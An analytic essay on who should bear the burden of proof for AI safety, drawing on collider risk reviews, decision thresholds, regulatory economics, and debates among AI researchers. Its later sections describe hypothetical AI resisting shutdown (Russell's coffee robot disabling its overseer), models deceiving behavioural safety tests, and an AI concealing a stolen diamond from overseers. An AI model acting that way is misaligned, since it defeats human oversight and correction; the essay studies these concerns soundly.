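In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) gives a more general reason for treating the two sides differently. The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency departments accept many false alarms to avoid sending home one patient with a heart attack. Criminal courts put the heavier burden on the prosecution to avoid convicting the innocent, even though some guilty people go free as a result. Price concludes that anyone dismissing warnings about human extinction from AI needs an exceedingly strong case, while the people giving the warnings can rely on a much weaker one.

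Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the booster seals argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. One NASA official said their recommendation appalled him, and the company's managers then overruled them. In effect, launching was the default, and the engineers had to prove it was unsafe. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

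Price's principle is a convincing reason to investigate a warning, but justifying a restriction takes more. Anybody can imagine a disaster large enough to make a tiny probability seem important, and a builder could imagine one that only advanced AI would prevent. Price's partial answer is to listen to experts. He points out that several of AI's leading scientists gave warnings, and that the editors of *Nature*, who had dismissed such warnings as fearmongering, had no comparable expertise behind them. But he acknowledges that there were major figures on both sides.

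### Would it amount to a ban?

The reader who thought that Akash's rule, taken literally, would ban all AI development argued that nobody knows what a proof of safety for an AI model would look like. In the reader's view, the rule would make sense if people already knew that some kinds of model were safe, because regulators could then check that a company was using one of those.

Asking for "evidence" instead of "proof" makes the rule easier to meet for models that are too weak to do much damage. A company can support a claim that its model can't help design a virus by showing that the model fails at much simpler biology. Changing the word doesn't help much for a model capable of serious harm. If no existing method can show that such a model is safe enough, the rule bans it until someone invents one. Supporters may well think that is the right result, but they should then defend the rule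 as a ban.

One can also object that the rule assumes the danger it is supposed to establish. Calculator makers don't have to prove that their products won't end civilisation, and on this view chatbot makers shouldn't have to either. The objection is fair against a rule that covers every new product, but weaker against Sachs's version, which requires somebody to produce credible evidence of a serious threat first. In the case of AI, some of that evidence comes from builders. According to *Affirmative safety*, the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. These opinions can't show how large the risk is, but they seem enough to justify asking the same companies for their evidence.

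Another worry is that such a rule would have blocked technologies people now depend on. Sachs quotes a parody by the science writer Ronald Bailey, in which citizens who want to leap must first prove to a "Federal Leaping Commission" that no living thing will ever come to harm. Early railways and electric wiring would surely have failed that test. They would have had a better chance under a rule that required acceptable risk, and their accidents were mostly local, so engineers could learn from them. Makers of drugs, nuclear reactors and infant cribs must now show that their products are safe enough, and they still sell them.

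Drug regulation can also be used to argue against caution, though. One reader warned Akash that the US Food and Drug Administration had often kept safe and effective medicines from patients, and suggested aviation as a better model. Another replied that aviation regulators have an easier job because extra caution about aircraft mostly costs money and few people complain about it, whereas extra caution about a medicine can lead to deaths. An AI regulator is likely to be accused of causing deaths this way too.

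Even if builders accept the burden of proof, the wrong test could make things worse. Another reply to Akash quoted a researcher's concern that checking a finished model for deception may be harder than training one that isn't deceptive, because the checker has to outwit a capable model. If the law treated a behavioural test as proof of safety, companies would have little reason to work on training models that don't deceive. Akash agreed that regulators should accept evidence about how a company trained its model.

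### Colliders and the proof of a negative

Physicists have already had to argue that a machine would not destroy the world. In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened on Long Island, people asked whether its collisions might create a black hole, destabilize the vacuum of space, or produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. The laboratory's director asked four physicists, Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek, to assess these risks.

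They argued partly from theory, which made a dangerous strangelet very unlikely, and partly from a natural experiment: cosmic rays had been striking the Moon at comparable energies for billions of years without destroying it. The comparison is imperfect because a strangelet from a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might break up in the lunar soil, whereas one from a collider could be nearly at rest. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up inside stars and make them explode, and astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often.

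The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva raised the same fears, and its owner, CERN, published a safety review in 2008. The reviewers estimated that cosmic rays hitting Earth had already produced as many collisions as about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. Under the 3/*n* rule for trials without a failure, that record alone would leave a risk of up to 3 in 100,000 for the LHC. Earth's survival is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to record its destruction. The reviewers therefore also relied on the survival of other stars and planets, which adds vastly more trials. For black holes, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which have survived even though they are dense enough to stop a fast-moving black hole.

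The builders could therefore come close to proving a negative, because what they planned to do had already happened many times in nature over billions of years. AI companies have no comparable natural record for highly capable AI systems, so their evidence has to come from tests, theory and whatever they can learn about a model's internal workings.

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thought that even the collider arguments had set too low a standard. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), he multiplied the physicists' limits by the number of people at risk. Dar and his colleagues had shown that the chance of catastrophe was below 2 in 100 million, which allows up to 120 expected deaths with six billion people alive. The most cautious limit in the RHIC review allowed 60,000. Kent objected that some of the physicists had treated these limits as reassuring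 enough by themselves. He did not say that the risk was as high as the limits allowed, and the RHIC physicists had theoretical arguments too. He calculated that the risk would have to be below about 1 in a million billion per year to be consistent with how governments regulate radiation. He wanted people to agree on an acceptable limit before anyone proposed an experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it.

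Price's comparison with aviation has the same problem. He takes roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. A one-in-10-million chance of killing all eight billion people still means 800 expected deaths.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out a different difficulty in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A safety argument gives the risk on the assumption that the argument is correct. If *A* means that the argument is sound and *X* is the catastrophe, the full risk is

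P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose an argument puts the risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if it did. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in 10 million, so the total risk is about 100 times the stated figure.

Such flaws occur even in careful work. In 1954, American weapons scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would be inert.

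With these numbers, if the physicists refined the same argument and lowered their estimate from 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion, the full risk would still be about 1 in 10 million. A second argument that didn't share the first one's flaws would help much more. If it also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and either argument alone was enough to keep the risk at 1 in a billion, the full risk would fall to about 1.1 in a billion. Arguments about the same machine usually share some assumptions, so the real improvement would be smaller.

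The calculation depends heavily on the risk if the argument fails, and the two sides will disagree about that number. A physicist may say that even if the cosmic-ray argument failed, there would still be no good reason to believe in dangerous strangelets. If the risk without the argument is 1 in a trillion, a flaw in it hardly matters. An AI company whose chief executive has put the odds of a catastrophe at 10% or more can't easily say the same.

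Suppose a company must keep a risk below the 1 in 100,000 limit from *Affirmative safety* and argues that the risk is 1 in a million. If the argument has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 100 if it were, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit. To meet the limit, the company would have to reduce the chance of a flaw to about 1 in 1,100. Improving its estimate of 1 in a million would not help, so it would do better to pay outsiders to look for mistakes in the argument.

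## How should the burden be set when neither side can prove its case?

When the evidence about an AI system is inconclusive, one way to decide whether to release it is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed harm. Releasing the system has an expected loss of *pM*, and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*. Blocking is therefore better when

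*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

Suppose a company has built an AI tool that finds security flaws in software, and a critic fears that criminals will use it to attack hospitals. The best estimate is a 5% chance that the critic is right. If so, releasing the tool would do $100 million of damage. If not, blocking it would cost the public $10 million, because flaws would go unfixed. The expected loss is $5 million from releasing the tool and $9.5 million from blocking it, so the company should release it. Blocking it would be the better choice only if the chance of danger were above 10/110, or about 9.1%.

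The critic therefore has the burden of persuasion, but it is a light one. New evidence that raised the probability of danger to 10% would be enough to block the tool, even though the tool would still probably be safe.

*Burden of Proof*, by the legal scholar Kaplow (2012), derives essentially this rule for decisions about future conduct, such as licensing drivers or approving drugs. Kaplow subtracts any benefit the harmful activity would have brought from the harm that a prohibition prevents, so *M* is a net figure. If the security tool would bring $10 million of benefits whether or not criminals misused it, it would have to do $110 million of gross damage for *M* to be $100 million.

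The formula gives the 50% standard of ordinary civil cases when the two mistakes are equally harmful, but Kaplow thinks they would be only by coincidence. He points out that nobody would use a 50% rule to decide on surgery without asking how the operation could harm a healthy patient. An examiner should also be surer of a driver who will carry hazardous substances than of one who will drive an ordinary car.

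High stakes alone don't favour either side. If *M* and *F* in the example were both a thousand times larger, the threshold would still be 9.1%, so the critic has to argue that *M* is large compared with *F*. Kaplow also treats the legal default as irrelevant in this setting, except to break ties. Whately's presumption in favour of existing institutions would then matter little, unless change is itself costly or hard to reverse.

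Not every argument needs a threshold. *The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) notes that courts have to make practical decisions, whereas people in a discussion often want only to raise or lower their confidence in a claim. A forum post that moves a reader's estimate from 5% to 8% has achieved something, even though the security tool would go ahead at either figure. A reply, *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010), argues that the law's long experience with burdens is a useful guide to ordinary argument too. That experience seems most relevant in arguments about a release, because someone has to act on them.

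### Who should pay for a test?

Suppose a test would catch 80% of dangerous tools and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. If the company releases the tool only when it passes, the expected loss is

5% × 20% × $100 million + 95% × 10% × $10 million = $1.95 million.

That is $3.05 million less than releasing the tool untested. A failed test raises the probability of danger from 5% to about 30%, well above the threshold, and a passed test lowers it to about 1.2%.

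The builder has better access to the tool, so it can run the test for $1 million, which brings the total to $2.95 million. An outside critic would have to spend $4 million, for a total of $5.95 million, which is worse than having no test. The test is worth running only if the builder runs it, so the builder should have the duty to produce evidence, even though the critic still has the burden of persuasion.

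The two sides may not agree on 5%, but the same test can be worth running at quite different estimates. The losses are in millions of dollars and exclude the cost of the test.

| Probability of danger | Better choice without a test | Loss without a test | Loss if the test decides | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 1.00 | 1.19 | None |
| 5% | Release | 5.00 | 1.95 | 3.05 |
| 20% | Block | 8.00 | 4.80 | 3.20 |
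| 40% | Block | 6.00 | 8.60 | None |

A builder who puts the probability at 5% and a critic who puts it at 20% disagree about who has the burden of persuasion, but both should want the company to run the test. For anyone whose estimate is below about 1.2% or above about 31%, neither result should change the decision, so they would need a more accurate test. Testing is most valuable when the probability is near the threshold. Between about 6% and 17%, even the critic's $4 million test is worth its price.

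However, a company may not want to test. If it had to pay for only a tenth of the damage, releasing the tool untested would cost it $0.5 million on average, less than the test. The duty to produce evidence therefore needs a penalty, such as blocking any untested tool. But at 5%, blocking the tool would cost the public more than releasing it, so a company might gamble that the regulator would give in. The threat is more believable if the law gives the regulator no choice.

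### Choosing the pass mark

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists, too, have to consider how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must judge whether it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and they should require stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. Rudner would want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

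Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that settling on a probability already means accepting a hypothesis about how strong the evidence is.

In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument to choices scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. One of her examples is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists who examined the same liver slides disagreed about which showed cancer. Counting borderline slides as cancer raises the risk of a false alarm but lowers the risk of missing a real harm.

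The engineers who test the security tool face the same choice. Suppose they score how much it helps an attacker and must choose which score counts as a failure. One cutoff gives the test already described. A stricter cutoff catches 95% of dangerous tools but flags 30% of safe ones. The stricter cutoff has the lower expected loss only if a missed harm costs more than about $253 million. If a missed harm costs $100 million, the stricter cutoff's expected loss is $3.10 million, against $1.95 million for the first cutoff. At $500 million, the losses are $4.10 million and $5.95 million.

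Engineers who pick a cutoff because it is customary are therefore judging how serious the harm would be, even unintentionally. A critic can challenge that judgment without disputing any test result. This is also a reason to report the scores as well as the pass or fail result, because readers who judge the harm differently can then apply their own cutoff.

### When the builder controls the evidence

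If builders have to produce the evidence, they also get some control over when to stop collecting it. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research and a regulator that decides whether to approve the product. In the model, the research results are public, and the company profits from approval whether the product is good or bad.

If the regulator has to decide at once, it approves the product when the probability that it is good reaches a cutoff. For the security tool, the cutoff is a 90.9% chance of safety, the same as before. A company that can choose when to apply keeps testing while the results are promising and stops as soon as the probability reaches the cutoff. If the tool started with a 5% chance of danger, its 95% chance of safety would already be past the cutoff, and the company wouldn't test at all.

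Now suppose the chance of danger is 20% and testing is free. Of 100 such tools, 80 are safe and 20 dangerous. By the formula in Henry and Ottaviani's paper, the company would get all 80 safe ones approved and also 8 of the dangerous ones, because some dangerous tools do well in early tests and the company then stops testing. The 8 mistakes cost $800 million. Blocking all 100 tools without evidence would also have cost $800 million, in lost benefits from the 80 safe ones. The public therefore gains nothing from the research, even though the company hasn't hidden or falsified anything.

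A regulator can ask for more evidence after a company applies, or commit to a higher standard in advance. If research is free and delay does no harm, committing in advance prevents both the approval of bad products and the loss of good ones. But companies give up on good products too early when research is expensive, and a demanding standard makes this worse. Henry and Ottaviani find that letting the company decide when to apply can then be better for society, even though more bad products are approved.

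An AI company can repeat an automated test thousands of times at little cost, so a fixed standard seems right for those tests. Trials in which people try to carry out an attack with the AI's help cost much more, and a very strict standard might stop companies from running them. For both kinds of test, a regulator could require the company to announce the number of trials and the pass mark before it starts. The regulator also needs to see every result, or at least know how long the testing went on, because otherwise the company could leave out its failures.

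### Waiting when a release can't be undone

A company can also wait and learn more before deciding. The case for waiting when a choice is irreversible goes back to 1974, when Arrow and Fisher published *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and the French economist Claude Henry also published on the subject. The OECD defines the resulting "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

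Suppose the company wants to publish the security tool for anyone to download and could never recall the copies. Researchers will know for certain in a year whether the tool is dangerous, and a year's delay costs $2 million if it is safe. The expected loss from waiting is 95% × $2 million, or $1.9 million, compared with $5 million from publishing now. The company should wait, even though the 5% chance of danger is below the 9.1% threshold.

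A temporary restriction changes the threshold because the loss from delay, *D*, replaces *F*. Waiting is then better when *p* exceeds *D*/(*D* + *M*), about 2%. If *p* is 5%, the burden of persuasion is on a critic who wants a permanent ban, but it is on the builder if the critic wants only a year's delay.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the company can't withdraw the tool after releasing it. If the company ran the tool on its own computers, it could. If, in addition, only a tenth of the damage would happen in the first year, releasing the tool now and withdrawing it if necessary would cost $0.5 million on average, less than waiting. The second assumption is that people learn something during the year. If they learn nothing and the company releases the tool anyway, the expected loss is $6.9 million, which is worse than an immediate release. So it is fair for Amodei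 to ask what people would do with the extra time.

The prospect of learning can even be a reason for less caution now. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) analyses a product that may be toxic, where the damage grows with total consumption. It compares two economies that face the same risk, but in one, scientists will learn more about it before the second period. People there have a reason to consume more now, because they can cut back later if the news is bad, but also a reason to consume less, because they will take larger risks later if the news is good.

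The reason for caution wins only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Absolute risk aversion measures how much people dislike risk, and prudence measures how strongly a riskier future makes them save. If *v* is the utility function, the condition is

−*v*‴/*v*″ > 2 × (−*v*″/*v*′).

In the standard case of constant relative risk aversion, expected learning gives an extra reason for caution only when that aversion is below 1. Economists often assume values of 1 or more.

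Publishing the security tool for download is closer to Arrow and Fisher's problem, because it happens all at once and can't be undone. Gradually giving an AI agent more customers, with the option to scale back, is closer to the problem Gollier and colleagues studied. Expecting to know more next year is therefore a much better argument for delaying the tool's release than for slowing the agent's expansion.

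### Economic models of AI regulation

Economists have applied these ideas to AI since 2023. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a society that learns about a new technology's risks over time. In this model, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is proportional to the productivity gains, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly. Scaling up costs and benefits together has no effect in the simple threshold formula, but it matters in this model, apparently because society can learn about the risks before more is at stake. Companies that don't bear all the damage adopt the technology inefficiently, and a single rule for all industries helps but usually doesn't fix this.

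People also learn about a technology by using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both learning by waiting and learning by doing. In the model, the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly how much it stands to gain. The paper shows that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the technology can grow in each period that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case result. Among policies that achieve this result, it is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon halfway.

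The speed limit works because the company is more willing to take risks than the public is. If the company chooses to go slower than the limit, its caution probably serves the public too. A builder could expand up to the limit without meeting any burden of proof, and the limit would rise only when the evidence justified it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the limit should be, but they say the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The absence of harm is weak evidence that going ahead was right. A release with a 20% chance of disaster turns out fine four times in five, and the formula would still block it if the potential losses were those of the security tool. Their point about learning is stronger, because a pause in 2023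 would have delayed that knowledge.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both the monthly risk of losing control of AI and the delay to development, since a long delay would let a rival catch up. In Gan's scenario, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving would take 2.9 months if all the company's computing power went to safety, and the full reduction would take 17.2 months. Development would normally take 18 months and the regulator allows 12 more, which gives the company 30 months in total. The two promises are therefore incompatible if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

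Gan also describes a policy that can keep both promises if safety research is somewhat more productive than that minimum. The company first puts all its computing power into safety, then develops its systems at the original pace. Because computing power keeps growing, that pace now requires a smaller share of it, and the rest can go to safety. At the lowest productivity for which Gan's policy is sure to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

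These figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. Anyone who promises a strict risk limit with little delay is making a claim about how effective that research is and should bear the burden of supporting it. Gan's model also includes the danger of running existing systems, which continues during a pause.

### Disputed costs and rival developers

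The formula is only as reliable as its cost estimates. If a missed harm from the security tool would cost $200 million instead of $100 million, the threshold falls to 4.8%, and a 5% chance of harm is enough for the critic to win without any new evidence about the tool. If the harm would cost $100 million but blocking a safe tool would cost $30 million, the threshold rises to 23%. People don't agree on a cost for human extinction, and a large enough figure pushes the threshold close to zero.

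If attackers shut down a hospital through a flaw that the tool would have found, the resulting deaths count toward *F*, just as deaths from misuse count toward *M*. A builder who cites such deaths should produce evidence for them, as should a critic who cites deaths from misuse.

A regulator doesn't always need exact numbers. If all reasonable estimates of the danger are between 1% and 8%, the tool is below the 9.1% threshold whichever estimate is right. If they range from 5% to 20%, the regulator should look for a test or consider waiting.

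Rival developers can reverse the answer. Suppose the chance that the security tool is dangerous is 12%, so blocking it costs $8.8 million on average and releasing it costs $12 million. If the regulator blocks it, there is a 50% chance that a careless rival outside the regulator's reach will release a similar tool with a 20% chance of danger. Blocking now has an expected loss of

50% × $8.8 million + 50% × 20% × $100 million = $14.4 million,

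so releasing the safer tool is better. A rule that also covered the rival would bring the figure back to $8.8 million, but such rules are hard to get. Gollier and Treich (2003) argue that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or when the problem is global.

Every company can point to a rival, so this argument needs evidence too. The builder has to show both that the rival would go ahead and that the rival's version would be substantially more dangerous than its own. If the rival's tool also had a 12% chance of danger, blocking the builder's tool would still cost less on average ($10.4 million) than releasing it ($12 million).

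## Who has asked whom for a concrete plan in AI safety research?

Safety critics and AI builders have asked each other for concrete plans about equally often. One of the first detailed exchanges began in May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued against donating to the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute warned that AI could wipe out humanity and hoped to develop a "Friendly" AI that wouldn't, so it was the builder in this dispute and Karnofsky was the critic.

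### Tool AI

Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) offered an alternative, which he called tool AI. An agent works out which action would best achieve some aim and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but shows the result to a person, who decides what to do. Google Maps, for example, ranks the possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought a very capable AI could work this way and would be much safer than an agent. He was bothered that the institute had published almost nothing on the idea. Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic nine years later, was one of the draft's reviewers.

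Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied that the alternative was itself underspecified. Karnofsky had written out a tool AI as a few lines of code. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky called four parts of it "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they would work. The program had to understand what the user wanted, predict the consequences of each action, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain the plan to the user. Jaan Tallinn, a donor to the institute, had already doubted the prediction step. According to *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion of the tool AI argument, he thought it was a convenient place to hide the difficulties.

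Yudkowsky argued that these gaps could be dangerous. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, and no human could check that the protein would fold as predicted. If the programmers told the tool to prefer plans that leave the user happy, it would favour plans that persuade the user to take drugs. He offered to show a neutral judge how any sufficiently clear specification would go wrong.

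He also rejected the complaint that the institute had neglected tool AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought the obvious solution was to merge humans with machines, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted AIs that value a certain kind of complexity, and other people preferred other solutions. No organisation can answer every alternative before anyone proposes it. That seems a good defence against the charge of neglect, but it was reasonable to expect an answer once Karnofsky had described tool AI in detail.

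Nobody had specified a Friendly AI, so the objection that tool AI was underspecified didn't show that the institute's approach was better. Yudkowsky concluded only that either design would need specialists who could spot such flaws, so the institute's work wouldn't be wasted even if Karnofsky was right.

Both men were partly right. The chatbots of 2022 mostly answered questions and left the decisions to people, much as Karnofsky expected. But one of his readers, a system administrator, had described a habit of writing programs that answer a question, then letting them act unsupervised once they prove reliable. AI companies later did the same with their chatbots, turning them into agents.

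### The robot and the coffee

In 2019 Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, represented the builders' side. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces the argument that followed on Facebook.

Stuart Russell replied with a simple example. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the person would intervene with probability *p*, leaving the button alone is worth 1 − *p* on average and pressing it is worth 1. The robot's best policy is therefore to press the button for any *p* above 0, even if nobody has given it a survival instinct or a wish for power.

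LeCun answered that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" not to include safeguards, and compared it to building cars without brakes. Zador added that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. Suppose the designers add a penalty *c* for pressing the button, and there is a chance *r* that retaliation stops the robot. Pressing is then worth 1 − *r* − *c*, so the robot presses only if

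*p* > *r* + *c*.

If *p* is 1%, a penalty worth slightly more than 1% of the coffee is enough, even with no risk of retaliation. So LeCun was right that a simple safeguard fixes this example. But the penalty applies only to that button. Zador himself remarked that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead, and Russell replied that he wanted to avoid that too. The designers would need another penalty for the force field, and one for every other method the robot might find.

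Each side wanted the other to be more concrete. LeCun said both sides were "arguing about the sex of angels" until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine. Russell didn't think he needed a design to see the problem with a machine that gets better at pursuing the wrong objective. As an alternative, he proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and avoid interfering with things whose value is unclear. Companies have since built the autonomous agents that LeCun said nobody knew how to design, so critics can now test some of these worries on real systems.

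LeCun and Russell drew opposite lessons from the same case. LeCun argued that people correct bad objectives, since Facebook stopped maximising clicks when bad effects appeared. Russell replied that Facebook had already put the wrong objective into a system used by billions of people. Both points are fair, and the disagreement is about whether there would be time to correct a much more capable system.

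Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. This is a disagreement about the standard of proof, but neither side had evidence close to supporting a figure like 99.9%, so LeCun's safeguards would not have met even the lower standard. According to *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, a later assessment, the debate probably didn't change many minds.

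### "What do you want the system to do?"

Some of the most insistent demands for specifics have come from MIRI. In late 2022, a forum reader objected to the idea of a pivotal act, a single decisive use of AI to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. The reader preferred several layers of protection, such as monitoring and more robust systems. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, asked what humanity should do instead. He said that if the reader wasn't sure, an example of a promising approach would do, along with a scenario in which things go well.

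In reply to Bensinger, the reader admitted that the original comment had offered no alternative and then supplied one. Under this alternative, governments and large companies would keep more powerful AI than individuals had, control access to computing power and monitor big projects. The reader would be more open to drastic action if one laboratory could soon build a system capable of destroying the world. Bensinger's question therefore revealed an underlying disagreement about how quickly dangerous AI would appear and how few groups would have it. It probably helped that he asked for an example and not a finished plan.

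Yudkowsky often asks researchers what they want their system to do. In one conversation, which a listener wrote up with Yudkowsky's permission, junior researchers started explaining how they would train an AI to have safe goals. He interrupted to ask what the AI would do in the world. He compared them to start-up founders who can describe their database in detail but can't name a customer.

Bensinger explained that MIRI cares about concrete descriptions because they prevent a proposer from switching between different systems when answering objections. Suppose someone proposes a safe AI that only helps biologists. When a critic objects that it would be too weak to protect the world from a dangerous rival, the proposer imagines it inventing new defences. When the critic replies that an AI that capable would itself be dangerous, the proposer imagines something more like a search engine. Each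 answer sounds reasonable, but no single system fits both.

One reader replied with a comparison to cryptography, where someone who invents a better way of protecting passwords doesn't have to say what people will do with their accounts. Another remarked that MIRI's own donors couldn't explain concretely how its research would help. Bensinger answered that MIRI had been trying to become less confused about intelligence, whereas the junior researchers were proposing a way to build a particular system. This distinction seems right, because not all basic research needs an application, but a plan for building something should include its purpose.

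### The challenge to publish

In August 2022 OpenAI published its approach to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. OpenAI planned to train models with human feedback, train other models to help people judge those models' work, and eventually have AI do alignment research. In *A challenge for AGI organizations*, Bensinger (2022) reported that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, disagreed with this approach but strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish it. Bensinger also relayed their challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans. Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had one.

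The argument was that a plan is useful even if events don't follow it, because it makes a company state its main assumptions in one place, where people can notice inconsistencies. The companies could leave out sensitive details, but the plan would have to be more concrete than a plan to build human-level AI and then be careful.

The second half of the challenge, which people mention less often, asked critics to critique OpenAI's plan without requiring them to supply a better one. Yudkowsky and Soares were thinking of writing a critique themselves, and they asked readers to write their own first so that MIRI's would be unnecessary.

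Some readers thought Bensinger should have shown the companies a draft, since they might have had plans that outsiders didn't know about. Another reader disagreed, saying that being expected to check with organisations first had doubled or tripled the effort of writing about them and stopped people from saying important things. Bensinger said he would publicise any correction from the companies. That seems a reasonable way to handle the risk of being wrong when critics can't see inside a company.

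### Does a flawed plan beat none?

One reader critique, *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, suggested that OpenAI specify which kinds of alignment research its AI assistants would help with and how people would evaluate the results. Evaluation is difficult because researchers disagree about which existing work is good, so it is hard to see how they would judge thousands of proposals from a machine. *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T* was harsher. It conceded that no other organisation had a realistic plan either, but argued that "reality doesn't grade on a curve" and gave OpenAI no credit for the comparison.

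In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, published that July, Soares (2022) had already argued that most research in the wider field neglected what he calls the sharp left turn. This is the point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behaviour does not. He compared it to how evolution shaped humans to reproduce, yet they invented birth control. He also named some research he found promising.

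Several researchers replied that Soares had described their work wrongly. One had contributed to a paper on making AI truthful but had never meant it as a complete solution. Another complained that Soares argued with imagined versions of researchers instead of quoting what they had written. This is a serious weakness, because a critic of someone's plan has to describe it accurately, even if, like Soares, he doesn't have to offer one of his own.

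Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI, estimated in 2023 that about 300 people worked on technical AI safety, compared with perhaps 100,000 on AI in general, and that about 7 of OpenAI's roughly 400 staff were on its team for aligning superhuman systems. He thought OpenAI's approach was probably the closest thing anyone had to a plausible plan, but complained that it felt like improvising and hoping for the best, which might do as a Plan B.

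He also described how the approach could fail. A future model might propose a more advanced AI, in hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and a method for keeping it safe, both too complicated for any human to check. The developers could ask the model whether the method works, but they could not tell whether its answer was honest.

Aschenbrenner was nevertheless optimistic that enough effort would solve the problem. One reader replied that the burden of proof should be on people who think alignment with human values in general is possible. Another thought this set the target too high, since an AI aligned with almost any psychologically normal person would be an acceptable outcome.

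Researchers who defend imperfect methods say the methods might work on slightly superhuman systems, which could then help align stronger ones, or might become part of something better. This is a good argument for doing the research and publishing the plan, but a poor one for building the system. Although a plan with a 60% chance of working is much better than one with a 20% chance, most people would want the company to wait for a better plan if failure means human extinction.

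### Builders and breakers

In 2021, Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described a research method that gives builders and critics different duties. A "builder" has to propose an algorithm for training an AI, and a "breaker" then has to describe a plausible way in which it could go badly wrong. The breaker doesn't have to show that the failure is likely or propose a better algorithm. The builder needs an algorithm for which the breaker can't describe such a failure, but doesn't have to show that it beats a rival.

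ARC used the method in a report that December on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI to report what it knows. The report's example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted footage looks good. But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. People would still see a diamond in the footage, even though the AI might know it was gone. ARC wanted to train an extra part of the AI, called a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

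A simplified version of the first round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes training the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer, and rewarding it for giving that answer.
2. The breaker describes a case in which the AI understands the vault much better than any human does, so it can recognise tricks that people would miss.
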